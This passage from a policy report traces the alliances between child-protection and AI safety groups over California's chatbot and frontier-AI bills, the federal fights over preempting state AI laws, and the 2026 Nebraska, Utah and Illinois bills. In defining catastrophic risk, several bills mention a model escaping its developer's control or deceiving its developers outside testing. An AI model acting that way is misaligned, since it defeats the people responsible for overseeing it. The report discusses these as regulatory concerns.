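Both bills passed by wide margins. SB 243 passed the Assembly 59 to 1 and the Senate 33 to 3, and AB 1064's final votes were 31 to 6 in the Senate and 60 to 8 in the Assembly. The main pressure on Newsom came from industry. On September 19, CCIA's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025) asked him to veto the bill, though it acknowledged that the amendments had improved it.

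Several trade associations now preferred SB 243. CalMatters reported that CCIA ended up supporting it, while Governing reported that CCIA still opposed the bill but liked it better than AB 1064. The American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups led by the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, wanted Newsom to veto both bills.

Newsom announced both decisions on October 13. In his veto message he called the interactions that AB 1064 addressed "abhorrent", but argued that such broad restrictions might unintentionally stop minors from using conversational AI altogether. He wrote that teenagers would live with AI as adults, so they needed to learn to use it safely and judge its answers. He pointed to SB 243 as a framework and promised to work on another bill the next year.

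The total ban the governor feared would have depended on how companies reacted. AB 1064 applied only to chatbots with all three features in its definition. A company could have turned off memory for children, or stopped the chatbot from asking unprompted questions about their feelings, and kept offering it as a tutor or translator. But from 2027 it would have had to do this for every user it had not reasonably determined to be an adult. With penalties of $25,000 per violation and possible punitive damages, some companies might have found it easier to shut out teenagers. The veto message did not discuss removing a feature. Common Sense Media (2025) had also made the fear easier to believe by writing in a June press release that an earlier version of the bill "would ban AI companions for minors".

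After the veto, Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign", and the group soon turned to a ballot measure. Lima-Strong found smaller sums in public records, though these did not include the final months. In the first half of 2025, the Chamber of Progress and TechNet, two other trade associations, each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying in California. CCIA reported $60,000, the American Innovators Network $40,000 and Common Sense Media more than $94,000. All these sums also covered other bills. The American Innovators Network spent over $50,000 more on online advertisements, some of which claimed that AB 1064 would "hurt classrooms".

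Access to the governor may have mattered more than advertising. Newsom signed both Padilla's bill and SB 53. Two people told Lima-Strong that Padilla had consulted Newsom's office on his late amendments, and Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, told CalMatters for *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* that the office had helped shape that bill's final amendments too.

### SB 53 and help in both directions

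SB 53 was Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt to regulate the most powerful models, after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the bill requires companies to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk if they train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and take in over $500 million a year. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

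SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without human supervision, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. Teenagers' suicides after months of conversation with a chatbot would not count, even if there were a hundred of them. The bill therefore did almost nothing directly for the cause of any child-protection group that supported it.

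The lists below show who took a public position. They come from three analyses the California Senate Rules Committee wrote for the final votes: *Companion chatbots* (2025), *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025) and *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

| Bill | Supporters in September 2025 | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, California State Association of Psychiatrists, National AI Youth Council | California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA, TechNet, Civil Justice Association of California, EFF |
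| AB 1064 | 23 groups, including Common Sense Media, Fairplay, the American Academy of Pediatrics in California, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Encode | California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA, TechNet, Civil Justice Association of California, CalBroadband, Chamber of Progress |
| SB 53 | 48 names, including Encode, Secure AI Project, the Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research, several unions, Common Sense Media and the Children's Advocacy Institute | California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA, TechNet and five other business groups |

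Three business groups opposed all three bills, so parents and AI safety groups had shared opponents before they had much of a joint programme. EFF, by contrast, opposed SB 243 on free-speech grounds, arguing among other things that requiring a suicide protocol regulates the content of speech.

Six organisations are listed as supporters of both AB 1064 and SB 53, and Encode is the only one of them that had led campaigns on catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research and the other AI safety groups that backed SB 53 are not on AB 1064's list of supporters. By late September the coalition for AB 1064 had grown to nearly 70 organisations, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom’s Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025). The supporters it names include the California Catholic Conference and the state's attorney general, but no AI safety group.

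Encode was not on AB 1064's list in July. By September 8 its vice president for public policy, Adam Billen, was warning in Common Sense Media's *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064* (2025) that AI "could become far more dangerous for children than social media ever was". Encode also had a practical reason to help Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee that heard SB 53 three days later. There is no evidence that this decided its endorsement of AB 1064, and Encode had already worked on Garcia's case and the complaint about Replika. But the endorsement cannot count as a sacrifice, since Encode stood to benefit from helping her.

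Help in the other direction, from child-protection groups to AI safety groups, was broader. Common Sense Media had supported SB 53 by July, and its head of AI, Bruce Reed, called the bill's passage "a triumph for transparency and trust" in *What They Are Saying*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office. In a September 24 letter published by Encode (2025), 23 signatories asked Newsom to sign the bill. They included Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction, ParentsTogether Action, the Children's Advocacy Institute and the Parents Television and Media Council. The legislature had passed AB 1064 by then, so these groups were not signing in exchange for votes on their own bill.

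Much of the letter explained how SB 53 would carry out the recommendations of an expert group that Newsom had set up after vetoing SB 1047. The other main argument was a comparison with social media. The signatories wrote that legislators had failed to act on it in time, and that the same companies were now building advanced AI and putting it into services that millions of young people use. They suggested that protections like those in SB 53 would have helped Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who disclosed the company's internal research. This stretches the comparison, because SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic risk or a violation of the bill itself. It would usually not protect someone with evidence that a chatbot was damaging teenagers' mental health. AB 1064 had contained its own whistleblower protections until September 5.

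Some of this support predated the chatbot campaign. In September 2024, while SB 1047 awaited Newsom's decision, ParentsTogether Action (2024) wrote to him that parents were "always playing catch up" with new threats to their children. The group's signature a year later is modest evidence that cooperation could last beyond one bill.

Independent audits were the demand that AI safety groups and child-protection groups most clearly shared, but neither side held on to it. SB 53 had once required independent audits from 2030, and its sponsors, including Encode, kept backing the bill after it lost that requirement. Common Sense Media did the same with AB 1064. Trade associations had opposed the audits in SB 243, arguing that checking general-purpose models would add significant costs without making users much safer. By mid-September, none of the three bills required an independent audit.

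## The fight over federal limits on state AI laws

In May 2025, the House passed a measure that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. If Congress had enacted it, California's laws on companion chatbots and on the largest AI developers might have had little effect. Lawyers use the term preemption when federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Congress had passed nothing on companion chatbots or catastrophic risk, so child-protection groups and AI safety groups both depended on the states. A broad ban threatened New York's new chatbot law, as well as SB 243, AB 1064 and SB 53, which were then before the California legislature.

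Each side therefore had a selfish reason to defend the other's laws. That reason would weaken if Congress spared child safety laws and blocked the rest. Supporters of preemption proposed versions of this compromise several times over the next year and a half.

### The ten-year moratorium

The House text took up about 450 words of President Trump's tax and spending bill. Poynter (2025) reported that it covered state laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) describes narrow exceptions for laws that promote AI, apply generally or carry criminal penalties. ARI is an advocacy organisation whose president, the former congressman Brad Carson, also leads a network of political committees focused on AI safety.

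Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, argued that fifty sets of state rules would drive AI development abroad and help China win the AI race. In reply, 260 state legislators from both parties declared their "strong opposition" to the plan. Researchers at the Center for Humane Technology and the AI Now Institute also criticised it, which put the ethics critics on the same side as safety groups they had attacked in 2023.

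The Senate was handling the bill under a procedure that excludes measures with no real effect on the budget, so Cruz tied the moratorium to federal funding. Under his committee's text of June 5, states that kept enforcing their AI laws risked losing their share of a $42 billion broadband programme. A revised text on June 25 called the ban a "temporary pause" and added $500 million in new funding. According to the Center for American Progress, these changes satisfied the official who rules on Senate procedure. Cruz maintained that only the new $500 million was at stake, but the committee's Democrats said the wording still put the full $42 billion at risk (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025). They also listed the moratorium's opponents, who ranged from the AFL-CIO, the main union federation, to the conservative Heritage Foundation.

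### The compromise on child safety

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was a leading Republican critic of the moratorium. She wanted to protect laws on child sexual abuse material and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which guards performers against AI copies of their voices. On June 29 she and Cruz announced a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and let states enforce "generally applicable" laws on subjects including child online safety. News From The States reported that it still blocked laws aimed at AI models themselves. SB 53 was such a law, so the compromise seemed to allow the laws parents wanted while blocking those AI safety groups wanted.

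The exemption might not have spared many state laws. To qualify, a law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. In *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued that this condition probably applied to every kind of law on the list. The ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so a court could easily find its burden disproportionate. The same reasoning applies to a companion chatbot law, which regulates only AI. Arnold and Bullock also expected that any company facing enforcement could sue to stop it.

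The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* put the case for accepting the deal, pointing out that Blackburn had halved the length of the pause and won specific exemptions. Child-protection groups rejected it within a day. Common Sense Media complained that the senators had written the new language without its input and urged the Senate to remove the whole provision, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. On June 30 it joined Encode, ARI and the Young People's Alliance at the head of a letter to Senate leaders from more than 130 organisations. The signatories included:

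- **AI safety groups:** Encode, ARI and the Future of Life Institute
- **Parents' and child-protection groups:** Common Sense Media, ParentsTogether Action, Mothers Against Media Addiction, ParentsSOS and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE)
- **Family-policy groups:** the Institute for Family Studies and the Center for Arizona Policy
- **Organisations with ties to more than one camp:** the Center for Humane Technology, Economic Security Project Action and the Social Media Victims Law Center, which had brought Megan Garcia's lawsuit

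This alliance was much wider than any that had formed in California, but it is weaker evidence of solidarity than the list of names suggests. The coalition mainly objected that the exception would fail because many state laws "burden AI systems by design". Child-protection groups therefore never had to choose between protecting their own laws and protecting everyone's. They did ask senators to strike the entire moratorium instead of repairing the exception, and they defended artists and consumers as well as children. But the AI safety groups got this defence of their laws by signing a letter that did not mention their main argument, catastrophic risk.

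Blackburn abandoned the compromise on the evening of June 30. In a statement quoted in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*, she said the provision could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She added that Congress could not block state laws until it had passed federal ones such as the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). Early on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it.

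Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove it after the deal collapsed, and PBS reported that only hours earlier it had seemed the moratorium might survive. Blackburn's opposition was also conditional. In her statement, she objected to preemption without federal protection for children, and a year later she was negotiating with the White House to exchange preemption for that protection.

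### The December 2025 executive order

Republican leaders tried again that autumn, this time through the annual defence bill, and gave up in early December. When the same groups learned that Trump might act by executive order, 22 of them wrote to him on December 5. The Institute for Family Studies' *Mr. President, It's Time to Put Kids First in AI Policy* (2025) reproduces the letter. Common Sense Media, Fairplay, ParentsSOS, NCOSE and several state family-policy groups signed it. Encode was the only signatory that had led campaigns on catastrophic risk, and it signed as part of "a coalition of child safety advocates".

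The signatories asked Trump not to sign any order that threatened state protections for children. They wanted Congress to write a federal standard that would leave states free to legislate on "future threats". Dropping the order would have protected every state AI law, not only those on chatbots, but all the reasons they gave concerned children and families.

Trump signed the order on December 11. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* sets out five main ways of putting pressure on the states:

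1. The attorney general creates a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
2. The commerce secretary publishes a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days.
3. States with laws on that list lose part of their broadband funding, and other federal agencies consider similar conditions on their grants.
4. Two federal agencies, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), examine whether federal rules can override state ones.
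5. White House advisers draft legislation that would preempt conflicting state laws.

Only the fifth item has an exception for child safety. It bars the advisers from proposing to preempt "otherwise lawful" state laws on child safety, and also exempts laws on data centres and on state governments' own use of AI. Stanford CIS (2025) noted that a draft leaked in November did not list these exemptions. Carson of ARI later called the promise to protect children a political concession, made because children's advocates had helped defeat two attempts at preemption in Congress.

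David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, presented the concession as broader than it was. "Kid safety, we're going to protect," he said, as quoted in *Trump's AI Executive Order Sticks it to Parents, Families, and States* by PACT, a group that campaigns against the sexual exploitation of children. PACT replied that nothing in the order stopped the new task force from suing over a child-safety law. Casey Mock, who teaches technology policy at Duke University, made the same point in NEPC's *Tomorrow's Mess*. After talking to governors' offices, Mock wrote that Sacks seemed to be misleading Republican governors about this.

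### How an exception divides the allies

If Congress had enacted the legislation the order called for, with a child-safety exception that worked, California could have kept SB 243's rules for minors. The law's requirement to maintain a suicide protocol covers users of all ages, so a court would have had to decide whether that part counted as child safety. SB 53 would have had no protection. According to Just Security, the White House most clearly wants to preempt laws that require reports from frontier developers or could make them liable for catastrophic harm.

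A child-protection group that kept fighting after such a deal would be using its money and its goodwill with Republicans on a law that other groups wanted. AI safety groups would have to continue without the parents, whose testimony had made preemption so hard to vote for.

NCOSE's response to the order shows how strong the incentive is to defend child safety laws alone. In *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI … What Does it Mean?*, the group's lawyers explained that the exception did not cover lawsuits or funding, and said that NCOSE had "vehemently opposed" such an order. But the letter they drafted for supporters to send to the Justice and Commerce departments argued only that child safety laws were not overly burdensome. This was a sensible use of a small organisation's influence, but it did nothing to defend other state AI laws. The Center for Humane Technology's *CHT's Response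 to President Trump's Executive Order on State AI Preemption* defended state action more broadly, citing fraud and job losses and asking for protection for citizens of all ages.

The fight weakened Colorado's AI Act more than any other state law. The act dealt with discrimination by automated systems, the ethics critics' traditional subject, rather than with AI safety or child protection. The order singled it out, and the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both challenged it in court. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a weaker law based on notices to consumers.

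### Two federal plans in March 2026

Blackburn published a draft bill on March 18, and the White House released its own legislative framework two days later. Both plans began with children but treated AI safety groups very differently.

The White House asked Congress for age assurance and for features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm. It also warned against standards that might cause "excessive litigation". Transformer's *The White House is trying to make AI a partisan issue again* noted that the four-page framework left out loss of control, biological weapons and reporting by frontier developers. Transformer read the framework as an attempt to split the loose coalition worried about AI by giving Republican voters what they cared about most. The contents fit that reading, but a White House that simply wanted light regulation might have written much the same framework.

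The White House also narrowed its promise to child-protection groups. In December it had promised not to propose preempting child-safety laws, but in March it asked Congress to spare only "generally applicable laws protecting children". Carson (2026) argued in *How the AI Framework Breaks Trump's Promise to Kids, Artists and Communities* that this exemption would not cover laws written specifically for AI. On that reading, states could still punish people for sharing abuse images and let families sue after a death, but they could not require companies to check their training data for such images or run safety tests before release.

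Carson had an interest in persuading parents that the exception was worthless, since his own cause needed them to keep fighting. But his argument is sound, because both movements wanted testing before release, and an exception limited to general laws would stop states from requiring it. He also noted that the White House had reportedly resisted bills on children and AI in states from Utah to Florida.

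Blackburn's draft, the package that ITIF thought too large to debate properly, offered child-protection groups KOSA, the ban on AI companions for minors, and a private right of action, which would let families sue companies over defective AI products. It offered AI safety groups reporting requirements for frontier developers. Duball reported in *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights* that the KOSA provisions would let states go further than the federal rules. One lawyer he interviewed thought the draft as a whole would preserve most generally applicable state laws on AI.

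People from both movements endorsed the draft. *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (Blackburn, 2026) lists ARI, the Alliance for Secure AI and the AI Policy Network among its supporters, alongside Maurine Molak, a co-founder of ParentsSOS whose son died at 16 after relentless online bullying. By supporting the draft, the AI safety groups entered the dispute over age checks. Their support is better evidence of cooperation than the 2025 letters, which required little sacrifice from their signatories. But neither movement had to give up its main demand to support the draft, so the endorsements don't show what either would do if forced to choose.

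Some privacy advocates thought the combination made the bill worse. Calli Schroder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) told Duball that an attempt to please both the president and people worried about AI's demonstrable harms had hurt the draft, which ended up entrenching industry's interests.

### The GUARD and CHATBOT Acts

While these larger packages stalled, senators worked on two narrower bills about children and chatbots. The comparison below draws on Mollenkamp's *Chatbot bills look to address safety fears as midterms loom*, Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* and Tulfo and Liu's *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* (2026).

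| | GUARD Act | CHATBOT Act |
|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Ted Cruz (Republican) and Brian Schatz (Democrat) |
| Main approach | Ban AI companions for minors | Give parents control through "family accounts" |
| Chatbots covered | The ban covers companions; rules on sexual content and suicide cover all chatbots | All chatbots, except listed types such as customer service and educational tools |
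| Age and consent | Companies must verify ages, possibly with government ID | Parental consent and strict default settings for children under 13 |
| Other provisions | Chatbots must disclose that they are not human; criminal penalties over sexual content | No targeted advertising to minors; limits on addictive features |
| Progress by June 2026 | Passed the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously in April; awaiting a vote of the full Senate | Introduced in April; Cruz had promised a committee vote |

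The vote on the GUARD Act was unanimous despite considerable doubts about the bill. Cruz voted for it but said it needed revision, because he read its ban as applying to all chatbots. The bill defines a companion partly by "interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user", and an analyst at EFF told Mollenkamp that this could cover an airline's customer-service bot trained to sound sympathetic. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group, was concerned about the bill's effect on AI tutors and language-learning bots. Alex Padilla, a Democratic senator from California, worried about the security of the data that age checks would collect.

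Neither the CHATBOT Act nor the GUARD Act dealt with catastrophic risk. Encode nevertheless endorsed the CHATBOT Act, whose author had led the Senate's campaign for the moratorium a year earlier. In June 2026, child-protection groups made the GUARD Act one of their conditions for considering preemption.

### The offer of June 2026

On June 8, White House officials met with NCOSE, the Rape, Abuse & Incest National Network (RAINN) and two conservative organisations, the American Principles Project and the Ethics and Public Policy Center. According to *White House's new push to block state AI laws* (2026), the officials asked whether the groups would support a package that would combine KOSA and a bill requiring app stores to verify users' ages with preemption of some state laws on children's online safety. Blackburn was negotiating a related deal that included protections against AI replicas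 of real people. It remained unsettled how far either proposal would override other AI laws.

Jon Schweppe of the American Principles Project, who attended, said the White House's thinking was that "a robust kid safety package is how you get to preemption". Officials were also looking for something that could win 60 votes in the Senate, which meant attracting Democrats.

The groups neither accepted nor refused, but asked the White House to add the GUARD Act or some other regulation of children's chatbots, and some pressed for narrower preemption. Schweppe said they would give up state child-safety laws only if strong federal rules on the same subjects replaced them. Another conservative advocate, who spoke anonymously, objected to accepting any broader preemption in exchange for a children's bill, because the preemption might "block some future action that we need on the state level".

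This is the clearest evidence of how these groups would respond to a serious offer. They were willing to trade their own state laws for good federal ones. They resisted a wider ban, which helped AI safety groups, but the reason they gave was their own future need for state laws, not loyalty to an ally. NCOSE and RAINN had both signed the June 2025 letter with Encode and the Future of Life Institute. The four organisations at the meeting did not include any AI safety group, Common Sense Media or ParentsTogether Action. The White House chose to begin with groups that were mostly conservative or focused on sexual abuse, so their answers do not represent the whole child-protection movement.

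Free-speech groups soon objected, according to Stan's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (2026). Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that child-safety groups were uncomfortable with preempting state laws and that White House factions were divided over how much to preempt. Blumenthal, who had written KOSA with Blackburn, said that preemption "should not be a part of it, period".

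The House had its own package of children's online safety bills, the KIDS Act, which included rules for chatbots. An earlier version cleared committee in March on a party-line vote. Demand Progress (2026), a progressive campaign group, led a coalition against that version because it would have overridden stronger state laws. In June the committee's leaders agreed on a bipartisan version. It set minimum federal standards that states could exceed and, Politico reported, left out preemption of state AI laws. The House passed it on June 29 by 267 to 117.

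Many child-protection groups still opposed the KIDS Act because the House version of KOSA had no duty of care, the provision they had wanted most for years. NCOSE's *House Should Reject KIDS Act That Benefits Big Tech, Not Kids* also warned that strong state protections would disappear. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee, said the final wording expressly let states pass and enforce stronger laws, including ones with a duty of care. On either reading, these groups opposed the federal bill because they considered it too weak on child safety, not for the sake of SB 53.

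### After the November elections

By the end of November 2026 Congress had not preempted state AI laws, but the executive branch had continued to try. In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override state laws like Colorado's original act. EPIC replied that the agency had no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

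The elections put Democrats in a position to write the next offer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their new majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and at least 56 to 44 in the Senate. Both fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, therefore expected that only light regulation could become law. Either a strong federal standard for frontier developers or a new preemption statute would need Trump's signature.

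The leading proposal is the FRONTIER Act, by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their June draft would have preempted state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". The bill as introduced would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for openness about risks, outside audits and incident reports. It would not affect protections for minors.

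The FRONTIER Act separates the allies' interests more exactly than any earlier proposal. In September 2026 California enacted SB 1119, which requires companies that run companion chatbots to undergo outside child-safety audits (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Under the bill as introduced, another state could probably copy that requirement, but it could not order the same company to let an auditor check its models for catastrophic risk. Child-protection groups could therefore stay out of the fight without losing any of their own laws.

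On November 19, Trahan proposed a different approach she calls "floor preemption", in which federal law would replace weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in place. If Congress adopted this, child-protection groups and AI safety groups could both keep their strongest state laws, and a special exception for children would matter much less. Someone would still have to decide which laws are more protective. That is harder for rules on audits and incident reports than for a ban on sexual content, because a state's rule may be stricter than the federal one in some respects and looser in others.

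## State bills that joined child protection and catastrophic risk

While Congress and the White House argued over preemption, legislators in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah put the demands of both movements into single bills (Pluribus News, *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety*). The drafters modeled the catastrophic-risk provisions on SB 53, California's 2025 law on the largest AI developers, and added duties to protect children who use chatbots. Parents who wanted safer chatbots and researchers who feared AI-designed viruses could now lobby for the same bill. None of the four bills became law with both sets of provisions intact.

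### One plan for two kinds of risk

Nebraska's LB 1083, which Senator Tanya Storer introduced on January 15, 2026, is the clearest example of this combination. The Nebraska Legislature's *Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act* (2026) would have required large AI companies to write, publish and follow a "public safety and child protection plan". The plan would have had to address "covered risks", which included both catastrophic risks and child safety risks.

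The bill defined catastrophic risk in almost the same way as SB 53. The definition covered a foreseeable risk of "the death of, or serious injury to, more than fifty people" or over $1 billion in damage, through the same three routes: weapons, unsupervised attacks or crimes, and loss of control.

The term "child safety incident" covered chatbot behaviour towards a minor that, from a human, "would be deemed to intentionally or recklessly cause death or bodily injury". Mental harm also counted if it amounted to "severe emotional distress". Because the test compared the chatbot to a human, the drafters did not have to decide whether a chatbot can intend anything. The threshold was high enough that a sexual conversation with a 13-year-old would count only if someone could show that it caused severe distress, although sexual exchanges were the largest category of harm in ParentsTogether Action's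 test of Character.AI.

The duties fell on two kinds of company.

| | Large frontier developers | Large chatbot providers |
|---|---|---|
| Who they are | Trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations; annual revenue of at least $500 million | Offer a chatbot that minors are likely to use, with at least a million monthly users; annual revenue of at least $25 million |
| What the plan must explain | How they identify dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, review them before release, use outside assessors, secure their models and manage risks from internal use | How they assess and reduce risks to children, and use outside assessors |
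| Before using a new model | Publish a summary of catastrophic risk assessments | Publish a summary of child safety assessments |
| Incidents | Report to the attorney general within 15 days; alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report to the attorney general within 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $50,000 per violation |

A company that both trained frontier models and ran a popular chatbot would have had to cover both catastrophic risk and child protection, while one that only ran companion chatbots would have written just the child protection part. The two halves had separate tests for which companies they covered. They shared mostly general legal provisions, including a ban on misleading statements, rules for internal governance and protection for employees who report dangers. Each maximum penalty is 0.2% of the revenue at which a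 company first qualifies, so the lower maximum for child protection does not necessarily mean that the drafters cared less about children.

The frontier half covered near misses better than the child half. Even if nobody was hurt, developers had to report the theft of a model, or a model that deceived them outside a test in a way that showed greater catastrophic risk. The child half had no comparable list, so a company might never have had to report that its chatbot gave a suicidal teenager dangerous advice if the teenager ignored it.

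The other states' child provisions had larger gaps. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (HB 286, 2026) defined a child safety risk as one that arises when a frontier developer's model runs in that developer's own chatbot. This definition excluded smaller companies' companion apps, so the bill would probably not have covered Character.AI, the app in Megan Garcia's lawsuit.

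The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, or HB 4705, would have required large chatbot providers to publish plans even if they trained no frontier models, but it used nearly the same definition of a child safety risk as Utah's bill. A company that ran only companion chatbots would have had to describe how it managed a risk that, under that definition, it could not pose. The Illinois bill also included severe emotional distress among the risks but counted only death or bodily injury as an incident.

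On catastrophic risk, HB 4705 went further than Nebraska's bill. It required large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year and prohibited them from using or releasing a model that posed "unreasonable catastrophic risk". The bill set no equivalent limit on releasing a chatbot that endangered children. The drafting in Utah and Illinois suggests that the frontier provisions received more thought than the child-protection provisions.

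### The hearing in Nebraska

Storer defended the combination before a legislative committee on February 9, arguing that child safety and public safety "are not separate problems" (Nebraska Legislature, *Banking, Commerce and Insurance Committee*, 2026, transcript). Storer said that the models that could cause a catastrophe also power the chatbots that children use, and that even their developers often do not fully understand them. This is true of ChatGPT and Gemini but less true of companion apps that run on smaller models, and it does not mean that one test can find both kinds of danger.

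Seven people testified in favour of LB 1083. They included two members of Mothers Against Media Addiction, a paediatrician, an official from the attorney general's office and representatives of the Nebraska Family Alliance and the Nebraska Catholic Conference. Only Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, a small nonprofit that helps legislators write AI safety bills, discussed bioweapons or systems that their makers struggle to control. Marion Miner of the Catholic Conference called both parts of the bill important but said the conference supported it "primarily for the child protection component".

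The witnesses therefore supported the bill for different reasons. Doris told the senators that his group worked on severe harm from advanced AI, and that it had helped develop the bill with child safety groups, religious organisations and the bill's two sponsors. The plan, the incident reports and the employee protections would have been useful to the parents even if they did not share his fears. Michele Neily, one of the two mothers and a retired FBI agent, said that technology companies had obstructed her investigations into drug sales on social media. Her experience was a reason to want such duties in place before a crisis.

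Storer also cited a poll of 500 registered Nebraska voters, in which 85% supported requiring safety protocols for critical risks and child safety. The question combined the two, so the poll did not measure support for critical-risk protocols alone. Nobody testified against LB 1083, though the committee received two letters opposing it.

Storer expected the bill to survive the White House's campaign against state AI laws. The December executive order had mentioned child safety as an area to leave to the states, and LB 1083 allowed companies to meet its reporting rules by following equivalent federal ones. Three days after the hearing, the White House objected to Utah's bill combining child protection and catastrophic risk.

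### Utah and the one-line memo

Representative Doug Fiefia, a first-term Republican, introduced HB 286 on January 19. The bill would have required frontier developers to publish safety and child protection plans, summarise their risk assessments and report incidents to Utah's AI office. The maximum penalty was $3 million, according to Deseret News.

Two AI safety groups supported the bill from the beginning. Encode gave $10,000 to Fiefia's campaign for the state senate on January 14, according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy*. It also paid for a poll on the bill and used the results in texts urging voters to contact their legislators. The Secure AI Project helped commission the poll and hired Greg Curtis, a former Republican speaker of the Utah House, as a lobbyist. Doris had registered to lobby in Utah the previous October.

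More than 90% of Utah voters supported every component of HB 286 in a January poll by Public Opinion Strategies. This high support is not surprising, because the bill mainly required companies to publish information. In a survey by the Sutherland Institute, a Utah think tank, 80% of respondents thought parents were mainly responsible for monitoring a child's use of AI, while 3% thought the state was. But 87% also wanted some or heavy regulation of AI businesses. These views are compatible, since voters can expect parents to supervise their children and companies to disclose what they know about the dangers.

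An opinion article in Deseret News cited a third poll, on catastrophic harm, that did not mention children. The Institute for Family Studies had surveyed more than 500 Utah voters, and over 70% wanted AI companies to face serious liability if their systems badly damaged public infrastructure or were used to seriously harm people. HB 286 did not go that far, but the result suggests that voters supported its half on frontier AI independently of child protection. The article openly defended both halves, quoting an earlier remark about the risk of superintelligence "beyond our control" by David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI.

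In a one-sentence memo to Utah's legislative leaders on February 12, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote that the administration was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "an unfixable bill that goes against the administration's AI agenda". The memo did not explain what was wrong with the bill or whether removing the frontier half would have satisfied the administration.

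ARI, the advocacy group led by Brad Carson, treated the memo as a broken promise to protect children. MacKenzie's *White House Pressures Utah to Drop Kids AI Safety Bill* quotes Carson's warning that Sacks would "steamroll any law that gets in tech's way". The complaint is fair in that the memo made no exception for the child protection plans. But Sacks's promise was to spare child safety laws, and much of HB 286 did not concern child safety.

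In late February, Jennie DeSerio, who grew up in Utah, wrote to the governor and three legislative leaders asking them to reconsider. Eight other parents signed the letter. Their children had died or been harmed after long use of AI-driven platforms. They called HB 286 "one of the most important AI safety bills in the country" and wrote that they had learned "at devastating cost" what happens when such bills fail.

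DeSerio's son Mason had died by suicide in 2022 after TikTok recommended a stream of videos about suicide to him. DeSerio supported HB 286 even though it would not have regulated TikTok's recommendations. She thought AI companies were repeating what social media companies had done, and that the public should find out about the dangers sooner this time.

On March 2, House Speaker Mike Schultz said that HB 286 would probably not get a floor vote because it "went well beyond protecting kids". He thought it raised "troubling" regulatory questions that legislators needed more time to consider. Kirk Cullimore, the Senate majority leader, objected that the bill regulated a general technology, whereas Utah's earlier AI laws had dealt with particular uses. The head of the state's commerce department made the same distinction between how companies develop AI and how they deploy it. The session ended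 on March 6 without a vote on the bill.

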